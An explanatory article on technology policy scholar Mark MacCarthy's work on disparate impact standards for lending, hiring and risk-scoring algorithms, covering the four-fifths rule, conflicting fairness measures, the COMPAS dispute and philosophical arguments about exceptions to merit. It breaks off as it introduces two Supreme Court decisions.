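# Mark MacCarthy on algorithmic fairness and disparate impact standards

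## Who is Mark MacCarthy, and what does disparate impact mean for an algorithm?

Mark MacCarthy is a technology policy scholar who teaches at Georgetown University and is a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. One of his subjects is algorithmic fairness, or how to judge whether a formula that scores or screens people for loans or jobs unfairly harms a protected class. A protected class is a group that US anti-discrimination law protects, such as one defined by race, sex or age. Lenders have long scored borrowers by formula. Employers and insurers now screen people in similar ways, and some use machine learning, in which software finds predictive patterns in past records without an analyst choosing the factors in advance. MacCarthy asks what standard such a system should meet when it predicts well overall but turns down one group more often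 than another.

### Career and writings

MacCarthy came to algorithmic fairness from industry. According to his 2021 CV from Brookings, he began as an economist at the federal workplace safety agency, then spent seven years on the staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. From 1988 he represented companies in Washington, first the broadcaster Capital Cities/ABC and later the card network Visa. From 2011 to 2019 he was senior vice president for public policy at the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a technology trade association. He also holds a doctorate in philosophy and has taught at Georgetown since 1999, so his teaching and industry work overlapped for two decades. ITIF's biography of him, from his SIIA years, lists algorithmic fairness among his research subjects in the same paragraph as his duties to member companies.

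His main paper on fairness therefore appeared while he worked for the software industry. He retired from SIIA in 2019, as he told Georgetown University's *GTA Alumni Spotlight*, and published a policy paper with Brookings later that year. Brookings discloses that Microsoft supports the initiative behind that paper and that Amazon, Apple and Facebook give Brookings general funding. It says donations do not influence its findings.

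MacCarthy gave some of his early views on September 15, 2014, at a Federal Trade Commission workshop on whether big data includes people or shuts them out. The FTC is the US consumer protection agency. In the workshop transcript (*Big Data*, 2014), MacCarthy, speaking as SIIA's vice president, started with the benefits ("I first want to do some marketing"). His leading example was credit. Someone without a credit score has little chance of a mainstream loan. The data company LexisNexis had found that traditional systems could not score 41% of Hispanics and African Americans, compared with 24% of the general population. Its new method, which used other kinds of data, could score 81% of the people left out. But the figures came from the company selling the method, and they don't show how many of the newly scored people scored well enough to borrow.

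MacCarthy saw no need for special laws on big data, which he called "just an evolution" of older data analysis. He wanted rules to depend on how the information was used and the harm it could do, with strong protections for credit and much lighter ones for a retailer's choice of who gets a catalog. He opposed relying on notices and opt-outs because most people would give up on them, and preferred to hold the company using the data responsible for using it fairly. He also did not think more information was always better, and gave the example of orchestras, which had hired almost only men until they put a screen between the players and the conductor.

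MacCarthy's exchange with Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, was the part of the discussion closest to his later work. Dwork wanted people to use big data to detect discrimination. She saw the central problem as measuring how similar two people are for each kind of decision, so that similar people get similar treatment. MacCarthy, referring to Kant, answered that this was an "almost philosophical question" and that arguments that seem to be about data often lead back to ethics. Four years later he based a long paper on that idea.

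*In Defense of Big Data Analytics* (2018), MacCarthy's chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy*, defends big data analytics, as part of the 2014 remarks did. The handbook's editors put the chapter in the part on the "pervasiveness and value" of tracking technologies and kept the ethical and legal reservations for another part.

The writings that deal with fairness or disparate impact directly are these:

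- 2017: *Algorithmic Fairness*, an issue brief that SIIA published under its own name while MacCarthy ran its public policy work.
- April 2018: *Standards of Fairness for Disparate Impact Assessment of Big Data Algorithms*, a 79-page paper on competing statistical measures of fairness and the moral ideas behind them, which also ran in the *Cumberland Law Review*.
- October 18, 2019: a comment to the Department of Housing and Urban Development, criticizing its plan to change the disparate impact rule for housing.
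- October 24, 2019: *An Examination of the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, a working paper on a bill to make companies assess their automated decision systems.
- Late 2019: the Brookings paper, which recommends how companies and government should test algorithms for disparate impact.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two theories of discrimination, and either can apply to an algorithm. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their protected class. MacCarthy's examples in the Brookings paper are a company that excludes a racial group from its hiring pool and one that makes only members of a protected class take a skills test. The economist Alessandro Acquisti, another speaker at the 2014 workshop, described an experiment that also gives an example of disparate treatment. His team sent applications with equivalent résumés to more than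 4,000 US employers and invented social media profiles for the candidates. Employers who looked the candidates up online were less likely to interview the Muslim candidate than the Christian one.

Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected class from a neutral rule, and it requires no discriminatory motive. Some statutes make it unlawful unless the rule's user can justify the rule. In *Silver Linings Playbook*, an article on the Fair Housing Act from the libertarian Cato Institute, Clegg notes that defendants can be liable even when a selection criterion is nondiscriminatory in both wording and application. MacCarthy thinks most of the legal risk for companies that use algorithms comes from disparate impact, since few of them set out to discriminate.

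A large disparity does not by itself break the law. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019), a set of slides by a Microsoft Research scholar, sums up disparate impact as "unjustified" and "avoidable". These correspond to the last two stages of the test that courts typically apply, in which the burden of proof shifts back and forth.

Suppose a retailer uses a model to screen 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, and the model selects 100 white applicants and 50 Black ones. The plaintiff must first show that the model causes disproportionate harm, and would point to those numbers. The burden then shifts to the retailer to show that the model serves a legitimate business purpose, perhaps with evidence that high scorers do better in the job. If the retailer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, which is another rule or model that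 serves the same purpose with less harm to the protected class. For example, a version without one of the inputs might predict job performance just as well and select 85 Black applicants. In employment law, this three-stage sequence is part of the statute.

A machine learning model may pass the second stage easily. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, found that under Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, an employer can justify a practice by showing that it predicts job performance. Data mining searches for such predictive correlations, so it gives the employer this justification even though many of the correlations will reflect old prejudice or flawed data. If Barocas and Selbst are right, the third stage matters most, and MacCarthy calls its search for alternatives "the most essential" step. An outside plaintiff is weakest at this step because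 the data and the model usually belong to the company.

This is one reason MacCarthy wants companies to carry out disparate impact assessments themselves. As he describes it, an assessment goes through the same three stages without a lawsuit. The company checks for a disproportionate impact, asks whether the system serves a valid purpose and how well, and looks for alternatives that would do less harm.

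### The four-fifths rule

The first stage requires deciding how large a gap must be to count. In employment, the usual rule of thumb is the four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, which flags a selection rate below 80% of the most favored group's rate. In MacCarthy's example, a company that hires 10% of its white applicants should hire at least 8% of its Black applicants. The retailer above, with rates of 10% and 5%, has a ratio of 50% and fails the rule.

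MacCarthy argues that a company whose algorithm fails the four-fifths rule should look for another that screens applicants effectively and meets the standard. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, are warier of tests that compare selection rates, especially when developers build a model to satisfy the test, which invites gaming. They also emphasize that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule, although developers often cite it as a measure of compliance. In their example, an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, which gives a ratio of 74%, low enough to be flagged under the rule.

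The rule is rough. If the employer selected 73% of Black applicants instead of 67%, the ratio would be 81% and the employer would pass, although it would still be rejecting 27% of Black applicants and only 10% of white ones. When there are few applicants, a single decision can also change the result. A firm that hires 5 of 50 white applicants (10%) and 1 of 12 Black applicants (8.3%) passes, but it would have failed if it had rejected that one Black applicant.

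### How a disparity arises when race is not an input

Leaving race out of a model does not prevent disparate impact. According to the Brookings paper, a system can produce a disparate impact if it uses variables that correlate with both the outcome it predicts and membership in a protected class.

Suppose a lender's model has a single input, whether the applicant has lived at the same address for five years. In every racial group, 10% of people with a stable address default on their loans, compared with 30% of people without one, so the input is useful for predicting default. Of 1,000 white applicants, 800 have a stable address, compared with 400 of 1,000 Black applicants. If the lender approves only applicants with a stable address, it approves 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. Black applicants are then approved at half the rate of white applicants, even though the model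 doesn't use race.

The difference in approval rates requires both correlations. If address history didn't help predict default, using it wouldn't improve a model trained on past loans, and the approval rates would be equal if it were equally common in both groups.

The lender could drop the variable, but that may achieve little in a large dataset. Pamela Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the 2014 workshop that rich data contain many redundant stand-ins, or proxies, for race or marital status. "You take out one, and it's like a Jack in the Box", Dixon said, because another comes up in its place. The lender's proxy also predicts default, so the lender loses some accuracy by dropping it.

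In this example, the base rate, meaning the share of a group that has the predicted trait, is 14% for white applicants and 22% for Black applicants, so 86% of white applicants and 78% of Black applicants would repay. The gap in approvals is far wider than the gap in repayment. Of the 600 Black applicants whom the lender rejects, 420 would have repaid, but the lender's one input is too crude to distinguish them from the 180 who would not have.

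### Other sources of bias in the model

According to MacCarthy, a disparity can be an artifact of the model itself for several reasons, including crude inputs. The remedy for crude inputs is more detailed information, and an example Dwork gave in 2014 helps explain why. Dwork imagined a small minority whose bright students go into mathematics and a large majority whose bright students go into finance. A quick classifier that selects for finance will work well for most people but miss the most talented members of the minority, which is unfair to them and a loss to whoever is selecting. A model that took group membership into account could select for mathematics in the minority and finance in the majority. Dwork therefore thought that withholding sensitive information to make a model fair could be a mistake.

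Another source is the choice of target, the quantity the developer trains the model to predict. MacCarthy's example is software that hospitals used to pick out patients for extra care. It sorted patients into risk categories by their average health care costs. But Black patients received less care than other patients who were equally sick, so they cost less and the software rated them as lower risks. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it recommended for extra care. With an unbiased algorithm, the share would have been 46.5%. Hospitals had used this and similar algorithms to manage care for 200 million people before researchers found the problem. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the software was predicting costs instead of health needs.

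The training data, the past records from which the model learns, can underrepresent a group, as when people with little access to credit have left few records of repaying it. The data can also reflect the prejudices of the people who made the earlier decisions. For example, Amazon trained a hiring algorithm for software engineers on historical data and found that it disproportionately rejected women. The company fixed some of the causes but could not fix others, and it abandoned the project.

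Tainted records are hard to detect by ordinary testing. Barocas notes that developers treat the training data as the truth, so a model that copies biased judgments will look accurate when tested against more of them. To correct the records, a developer would have to know what an objective assessor would have decided, or how a rejected person would have done under fair conditions. MacCarthy is more hopeful about repairs. He suggests oversampling, which gives an underrepresented group's records more weight, and correcting the data after the fact. Barocas and Selbst, whom he cites on how bias gets into a model, say that when past intentional discrimination has shaped the data, there is often "no obvious method" of adjusting them. Amazon's experience fits their view better than his. Oversampling addresses a shortage of records, but if the records are prejudiced, giving them more weight repeats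 the prejudice.

In all these cases, MacCarthy advises companies to adopt a technical fix whenever it reduces the disparity at reasonable cost. He also accepts that there may be no such fix, because a disparity can reflect real inequalities outside the model. In the lending example, perfect information would still leave approval rates of 86% and 78%. To narrow that gap further, a lender would have to approve some people who will default or reject some who would repay. MacCarthy regards that step as a "normative" judgment, one that reduces accuracy and may expose the company to a claim of disparate treatment.

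## Which measures of fairness does MacCarthy compare, and why do they conflict?

A lender that has made every technical fix it can afford still has to choose what kind of equality to aim for. MacCarthy's 2018 paper, *Standards of Fairness for Disparate Impact Assessment of Big Data Algorithms*, compares different measures of equality. Some are incompatible, so a company usually can't keep a promise to be fair by every measure.

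### Group fairness and individual fairness

MacCarthy divides the measures into group fairness and individual fairness. Group fairness covers statistical parity and equal error rates. Individual fairness holds that a model should aim only at accurate prediction, and it is met when the model is equally accurate for everyone. Supporters of group fairness will accept somewhat unequal accuracy to protect a vulnerable group. MacCarthy links the choice between the two to an older dispute about whether anti-discrimination law targets practices that disadvantage groups or the arbitrary misclassification of individuals.

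Computer scientists usually mean something else by individual fairness. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), following a 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues, describes it as a comparison between individuals, based on the old idea of treating likes alike. Dwork argued for the same rule at the 2014 workshop. MacCarthy calls equal predictive accuracy the statistical "image" of that rule, but a model can satisfy one and break the other. Suppose that, among applicants with the same weak file, a lender refuses those whose surnames begin with A to M and approves the rest. Its refusals could still be correct equally often for Black and white applicants, even though people with identical files got different decisions.

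Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, draws on political and legal philosophy to argue that the two ideals do not fundamentally conflict. Even if Binns is right, the mathematical conflict that MacCarthy describes remains, because it is between predictive parity and equal error rates, both of which compare groups.

### The measures and their formulas

Take "predicted to default" as the positive result, and suppose the lender refuses everyone who gets it. Four counts then describe how the model treats a group of N applicants:

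- True positives (TP) are refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- False positives (FP) are refused applicants who would have repaid.
- False negatives (FN) are approved applicants who default.
- True negatives (TN) are approved applicants who repay.

The definitions below follow Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, adapted to lending.

| Measure | What must be equal in every group | Meaning for the lender |
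|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | (TN + FN) / N | Share of applicants approved |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value, PPV = TP / (TP + FP) | Share of refusals that are right |
| Equal error rates | False positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN) | Share of good borrowers refused |
| | False negative rate, FNR = FN / (FN + TP) | Share of defaulters approved |

The important difference between predictive parity and equal error rates is their denominators. Predictive parity compares groups by positive predictive value (PPV), the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. Error rates are calculated separately for people who would have repaid and people who would have defaulted, as the share of each that the lender misjudged. A good borrower cares about the false positive rate, the chance of being refused despite being able to repay, while a lender deciding how far to trust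 a prediction cares about the PPV.

Calibration is a related standard for models that produce a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. It requires each score to correspond to the same chance of default in every group. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once the lender picks a cutoff, because the people beyond the cutoff may have more extreme scores in one group than in the other.

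Chouldechova also thinks the measures suit different settings. Statistical parity makes sense for hiring or admissions, where an institution may want to select the same proportion of each group, but it is hard to justify for predicting crime.

### Why predictive parity and equal error rates conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, here the share of applicants who would default. Of N applicants, pN would default and (1 − p)N would repay. The lender misses a share FNR of the defaulters, so it correctly refuses (1 − FNR) × pN people. For every correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of good borrowers refused, and dividing that by all the good borrowers, (1 − p)N, gives Chouldechova's equation:

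FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are also the same. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate. The only exception is a model that never refuses a good borrower, because its false positive rate is zero in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required calibration in each group. They also required that people who will default have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that people who will repay have the same average score, y, in both groups. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate p, the share of people who will default, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). With the same x and y, this can hold for two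 different base rates only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means that the model predicts everyone perfectly.

A scoring method can therefore meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to human judges and loan officers who estimate risk without a computer.

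### A loan example

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 20% of group A and 40% of group B would default. The lender's model satisfies predictive parity, since 60% of the people it refuses in each group would have defaulted. It also approves 40% of the people in each group who would default. The last column shows the result if the lender gives group B the same error rates as group A.

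| | Group A | Group B, same PPV as A | Group B, same error rates as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| Refused who would have defaulted | 120 (60%) | 240 (60%) | 240 (80%) |
| Good borrowers refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 600 (26.7%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Defaulters approved | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Approval rate compared with A's | – | 0.75 | 0.875 |

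Under predictive parity, a good borrower in group B is more than two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in group A, and the ratio of approval rates is below the four-fifths mark. Equal error rates remove the gap in refusals of good borrowers and bring the ratio above 0.8, but they violate predictive parity because refusals are then correct 80% of the time in group B and only 60% of the time in group A.

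The lender could not achieve the results in the last column by moving its cutoff for group B. A more lenient cutoff would reject fewer good borrowers but approve more defaulters, while the last column has fewer mistakes of one kind and no more of the other. To achieve those results, the lender would need better information about group B. Without it, the lender would probably have to make less accurate predictions for group A than it could.

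The lender could instead keep the PPV at 60% and lower group B's false positive rate to 10% by refusing only 150 people in that group, 90 of whom would have defaulted. But it would then approve 310 of group B's 400 defaulters, so the groups would have unequal false negative rates instead of unequal false positive rates.

Statistical parity also conflicts with equal error rates here. To approve 80% of group B, the lender can refuse only 200 people, so at least 200 of the 400 defaulters would get loans. That is a false negative rate of at least 50%, compared with 40% in group A. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* describes how enforcing parity harms individuals when the groups' true scores differ, because it means selecting some people from the disadvantaged group and rejecting similarly qualified people from the other.

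The example also shows that "equally accurate" is ambiguous, so a company that says its model is equally accurate for everyone needs to specify which kind of accuracy it means. Predictive parity, as Chouldechova defines it, concerns only the refusals. Among approved applicants in the first two columns, 10% default in group A and 26.7% in group B. The model's overall accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are right, is 84% for group A and 68% for group B.

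### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known real case is COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked whether each defendant was arrested again within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

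| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, and both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova found that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the same data reoffended, so a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. She also found a large imbalance in error rates at a cutoff of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cutoff that some critics thought was too low.

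Her equation doesn't determine how large each gap must be. ProPublica's counts put the Black false positive rate at 1.91 times the white one. That ratio is the product of 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the lower false negative rate for Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher PPV, which narrows the gap. The base rates therefore explain much of the gap, but how the tool's errors were split between false positives and false negatives also mattered.

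According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's summary of MacCarthy's 2019 essay, both titled *The Ethical Character of Algorithms*, the essay presents critics, who point to the mistaken high-risk labels, and defenders, who say that predictions of reoffending are right about 60% of the time for both races. MacCarthy concludes that the algorithm "inevitably has an ethical character", because choosing a measure means taking a position on what fairness requires. He also worries that such scores shift the focus of sentencing from punishment to whether someone is safe to release.

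MacCarthy was less careful in Brookings' *Fairness in algorithmic decision making*, where he wrote that COMPAS is "twice as likely to commit errors" with Black people as with white people. That is roughly true only of false positives. White defendants who reoffended were about 1.7 times as likely as Black defendants who reoffended to have been rated low risk. Across both kinds of error, COMPAS misclassified 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white defendants.

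*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica made a mistake in building its dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the PPV but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Chouldechova's base rates come from the same data, so they are probably too high as well.

The data record arrests rather than crimes. Castro, in *Just Machines*, notes that for many types of crime, Black and white people offend at similar rates but police arrest Black people much more often. In that case, policing accounts for some of the difference in base rates and affects all the error rates calculated from arrests. Castro argues that neither calibration, which is closely related to predictive parity, nor equal false positive rates is necessary or sufficient for fairness.

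### Objections to the measures

Raghavan and Kim focus on tests that compare selection rates, including the four-fifths rule. Because that rule is unreliable when there are few applicants, courts often use tests of statistical significance, which measure how easily a gap could arise by chance. The two kinds of test can give different results. In one of their examples, a firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. It fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level under a standard chi-squared test.

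Even with better statistics, a company wouldn't know whether it had selected the right people. In the loan example, the lender that refuses only 150 people in group B approves 85% of the group and easily passes the four-fifths rule, but it also lends to 310 people who will default. Raghavan and Kim recommend combining selection rates with other measures while a model is still in development, when the developer has information that an outside plaintiff would lack.

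MacCarthy can accept most of this objection, because he wants developers to test their models before release and treats a selection-rate test as only the start of the assessment. Selection rates are also practical to use because they require only a record of who was selected. A lender has to estimate its false positive rate, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The objection is stronger against MacCarthy's advice that a company failing the four-fifths rule should look for an algorithm that passes. That advice makes the test a target, which is the use that worries Raghavan and Kim most.

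Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, doubts that any of these measures tells us much about what happens to people. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, he asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Judges would still have detained people for crimes they had not committed, based on scores that are hard to understand or challenge.

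Narayanan's other main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. One video interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that chose people at random would be useless but would still do well on some fairness measures. For example, a lender that refused applicants by lottery would have statistical parity and equal error rates, apart from chance variation.

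The best reply is in Narayanan's own essay. The textbook treats fairness measures as diagnostics that may reveal that a larger system is discriminatory, and says developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. A disparate impact assessment can use them as diagnostics. It also tests whether the system serves a valid purpose and how well, and a lottery would fail that test. Narayanan also credits the fairness movement with some results, such as Amazon's decision to scrap its hiring tool.

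The reply works better for hiring software than for COMPAS. An assessment can show that a tool doesn't predict anything, but it can't settle whether the state should detain people because of a prediction, or guarantee them an appeal. MacCarthy raises the question about sentencing in his essay, and he warned in a Brookings publication that adjusting algorithms can't replace reforms in criminal justice, housing and employment. A company can use his measures to find a disparity, but not to establish that it should be using the system at all.

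## Why does MacCarthy allow exceptions to merit, and would the courts?

When a company has good reason to use its system but its tests reveal a disparity that better data won't remove, it can leave the model alone or give up some accuracy to narrow the gap. MacCarthy thinks giving up accuracy is sometimes right. In the 2018 paper, he starts his argument with the purpose of anti-discrimination law, then discusses whether people are entitled to the rewards of their talents, and finally considers what the Supreme Court would allow.

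### Two purposes for anti-discrimination law

Anti-discrimination law is meant to end the subordination of disadvantaged groups under one theory, and to stop the arbitrary misclassification of individuals under another. An employer arbitrarily misclassifies someone, for example, by rejecting a good candidate over a trait unrelated to the job. According to MacCarthy, people who favor statistical parity or equal error rates want to reduce subordination, while data scientists who favor individual fairness want to avoid misclassification.

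Under both theories, it is wrong for an employer to refuse to interview qualified Muslims. But the theories can lead to different judgments about the lender with perfect information, which would approve 86% of white applicants and 78% of Black applicants. An opponent of misclassification has no complaint, because this lender misclassifies nobody, but an opponent of subordination might still object if past exclusion caused the gap in repayment and the refusals widen it.

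The theories and measures match only loosely, though. A false positive is a misclassification, so a good borrower whose group faces a higher false positive rate can also complain as an individual.

Legal scholars usually make a somewhat different distinction, which becomes important in court. Barocas and Selbst call the two major theories antisubordination and anticlassification. Supporters of anticlassification object to sorting people by race or sex, even when it would make a decision more accurate. They would be troubled by Dwork's imagined classifier, which looks for mathematicians in one group and financiers in the other, although it would please someone who opposes misclassification.

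### Nozick and Rawls on rewarding talent

MacCarthy argues that accuracy-only standards gain strength from the principle that rewards should follow talents and skills. If a job ought to go to the best candidate, departing from accurate prediction denies the job to someone with a claim to it. He tests the principle by contrasting the philosophers Robert Nozick and John Rawls.

Nozick, a libertarian, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to what their talents bring them. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Nozick held that even if Chamberlain did nothing to deserve his natural gifts, they are his and the fans gave the money freely, so nobody may take it away to restore equality.

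Nozick's views fit poorly with the case for accuracy-only models, however. He rejected any rule that rewards must follow merit, because people's free choices would keep upsetting it. His theory protects a lender's freedom to lend its own money as it likes, whether or not it judges borrowers accurately. He also thought that current holdings are just only if their history is just. Where past injustice has shaped who owns what, he tentatively suggested a rough rule of arranging society so that the worst-off group does as well as possible.

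That concession matters for credit. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) note in *Modernizing Fair Lending* that descendants of the victims of redlining have less wealth than their peers. Redlining was the federally sanctioned practice of marking neighborhoods, many of them Black, as bad risks for mortgages. A lender whose model favors wealthier applicants will perpetuate some of that disadvantage, however accurate the model is. Nozick's theory gives a reason to repair the damage, but it doesn't obviously make a lender responsible for doing so if the lender had no part in causing it.

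Rawls, by contrast, argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves their natural abilities any more than they deserve to be born into a rich family. He called both "arbitrary from a moral point of view". He thought people who do what a just system rewards are entitled to the reward, but only because the system's rules promise it. He wanted those rules to give people with the same talent and ambition the same prospects, whatever their class. Even then, he accepted inequalities in income and wealth only if they worked to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

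On this view, a rule that made allowances for a disadvantaged group would not take from the talented anything that was already theirs. But Rawls wrote his principles for society's main institutions, and they don't determine how a bank should set a cutoff. His principle of opportunity also compares people of equal talent, so it supports making up for poor schooling more clearly than it supports equal approval rates regardless of risk.

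### The cost of an exception

MacCarthy argues for an exception to the merit principle that would allow group fairness measures. This is a moderate position, because the principle would still apply elsewhere. A strict follower of Rawls would not need an exception, because on that view talented people have no prior claim to reward. A follower of Nozick would not let the state impose one, except perhaps to repair a past injustice.

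Exceptions to merit can do harm. To close its gap in approvals, the lender with perfect information must either approve 80 Black applicants who will default or refuse 80 white applicants who would repay.

In the first case the lender loses money, but the 80 borrowers may also suffer, since a default can damage their credit for years. Caro and colleagues make a similar point about lenders that equalize outcomes by approving people at random. The argument for an exception is therefore weaker in lending than in hiring, where someone hired despite narrowly missing the usual standard gets a salary and a chance to learn the job. But the number of vacancies is often fixed, so another applicant loses the place.

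### Whether the scores measure merit

Binns questions whether a group adjustment has to be an exception to merit. He imagines a college that compares applicants by their scores on the SAT, an admissions test. An applicant who took the exam in a second language may be more able than a native speaker with the same score. If the college concludes that adversity lowers group A's scores by an average of 100 points, it can treat a 1,500 from group A as equal to a 1,600 from group B. This is still individual fairness in the computer scientists' sense, because the college corrects its measure of similarity and then treats similar people alike. The college could also act on the same belief by adopting statistical parity.

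If the college instead believes the gap comes from personal choices, it can compare raw scores or require equal calibration, which Binns classes as a group measure. He concludes that the real conflict is between beliefs about what causes disparities. In the COMPAS dispute, he associates equal false positive rates with the belief that the underlying gap reflects structural bias, and calibration with the belief that the gap is benign.

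This improves on MacCarthy's division because it identifies something people can investigate. But knowing the cause of a gap doesn't always settle what to do about it, as Binns's lending example shows. A bank finds that women have worse repayment records than men, partly because clerks have been more lenient with men who paid late, and partly because women are more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. Correcting for the clerks' leniency makes the predictions more accurate, so it is consistent with judging applicants on merit. The unpredictable expenses, however unjust their origin, may make default more likely. If so, a bank that ignores them will make more bad loans, and it needs something like MacCarthy's exception to justify ignoring them.

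The adjustment is also based on group averages, so a wealthy applicant from group A gets the 100 points and a poor applicant from group B does not. Binns would reply that every statistical model generalizes in this way, even an individually fair one, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. Someone who insists on being judged purely as an individual is therefore objecting to the use of statistical models in general, not just to this adjustment.

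### Error rates as a warning sign

The legal philosopher Hellman (2020) defends error rates on different grounds in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe. If refusals are right 60% of the time in both groups, a lender knows how confident to be that a refused applicant would have defaulted. Fairness usually concerns how to treat people, so she considers predictive parity ill-suited to measuring it.

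Hellman looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the loan example with predictive parity, that ratio was 0.25 in group A (10% to 40%) and 0.67 in group B (26.7% to 40%). The lender's mistakes in group B therefore fell more heavily on good borrowers. Hellman argues that this difference gives reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the model is compounding an earlier injustice, though she does not consider the difference itself unfair.

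Equal ratios don't prove that a model is fair, either. Refusing one-fifth of group B at random would also give a ratio of 0.25 (20% to 80%), even though random refusals have no predictive value.

A lender would also find it hard to separate belief from treatment, because it acts on its predictions. When the lender in the loan example equalized error rates, its refusals were right less often in group A than in group B, so an applicant from group A could fairly complain that the lender had refused people like them on weaker evidence.

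Unlike Hellman, Hinsch makes equal predictive values the only test of whether a computational procedure discriminates. He also holds that distributive justice requires the burdens on individuals to be proportionate and to fit a just overall distribution. This may leave room for MacCarthy's exception, but on grounds of distributive justice, not discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, is closer to Hellman. He argues that in ordinary hiring, people don't consider a lack of calibration unfair bias.

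Hellman prefers to make the model more accurate overall, if necessary by using race to decide which other facts it counts. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. A model given each defendant's race could count housing instability only where it was informative. This would reduce the unfairness without sacrificing accuracy, so it needs no exception to merit, but the law would have to allow the model to use race.

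### Outcomes and validity in lending

Critics of disparate impact law often say it defeats merit. President Trump's executive order of April 2025 against disparate impact liability has "Meritocracy" in its title. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, the order's stated goal is to eliminate the use of such liability as far as possible.

A reply can draw on Caro and colleagues, who argue that regulators and courts have judged lenders almost entirely by outcomes, such as approval rates and interest rates, and have neglected validity, meaning how well a lender's predictions identify people who will repay. Credit scores predict default less well for minority applicants, partly because their credit reports contain less data. A lender can therefore fail to identify creditworthy minority borrowers in particular, and someone who believes in merit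 should object to that as strongly as anyone. Caro and Nelson (2024) point out in *The Arity of Disparity* that the search for a less discriminatory alternative has also concentrated on parity of decisions.

However, better predictions can widen the gap in approvals. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 40%, and approves 80% of group A. From its limited records on group B, it predicts a 30% chance of default for 800 of 1,000 applicants and a 70% chance for the other 200, so it also approves 80% of group B. It then buys better data and predicts a 10% chance of default for 600 of the 800 and a 90% chance for the other 200, so it now approves only 60% of group B.

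| Group B | Thin records | Better records |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 600 |
| Approved who default | 240 | 60 |
| Good borrowers refused | 60 | 80 |
| Approval rate compared with A's | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The lender now avoids 180 defaults, though it also refuses 20 more good borrowers. But it fails the four-fifths rule, which it passed before. A regulator that looked only at outcomes would consider the change a worse result.

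In the 2024 paper, Caro and colleagues used a simulated lender to study this trade-off and proposed that regulators balance the two kinds of disparity, deciding for themselves how much each should count. In *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) recommend only that regulators explicitly recognize differences in validity, and they leave the tension with equal outcomes for future work. The reply to the charge about merit is strongest when it is limited to this narrower recommendation. A regulator that accepts less validity in exchange for more equal outcomes has to defend the weights it chose, and it needs an argument like MacCarthy's.

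### *Ricci* and *Inclusive Communities*

MacCarthy also asks how far Supreme Court decisions would let a designer build or modify an algorithm to move toward statistical parity or equal error rates. When he wrote in 2018, two fairly recent decisions supported different answers.

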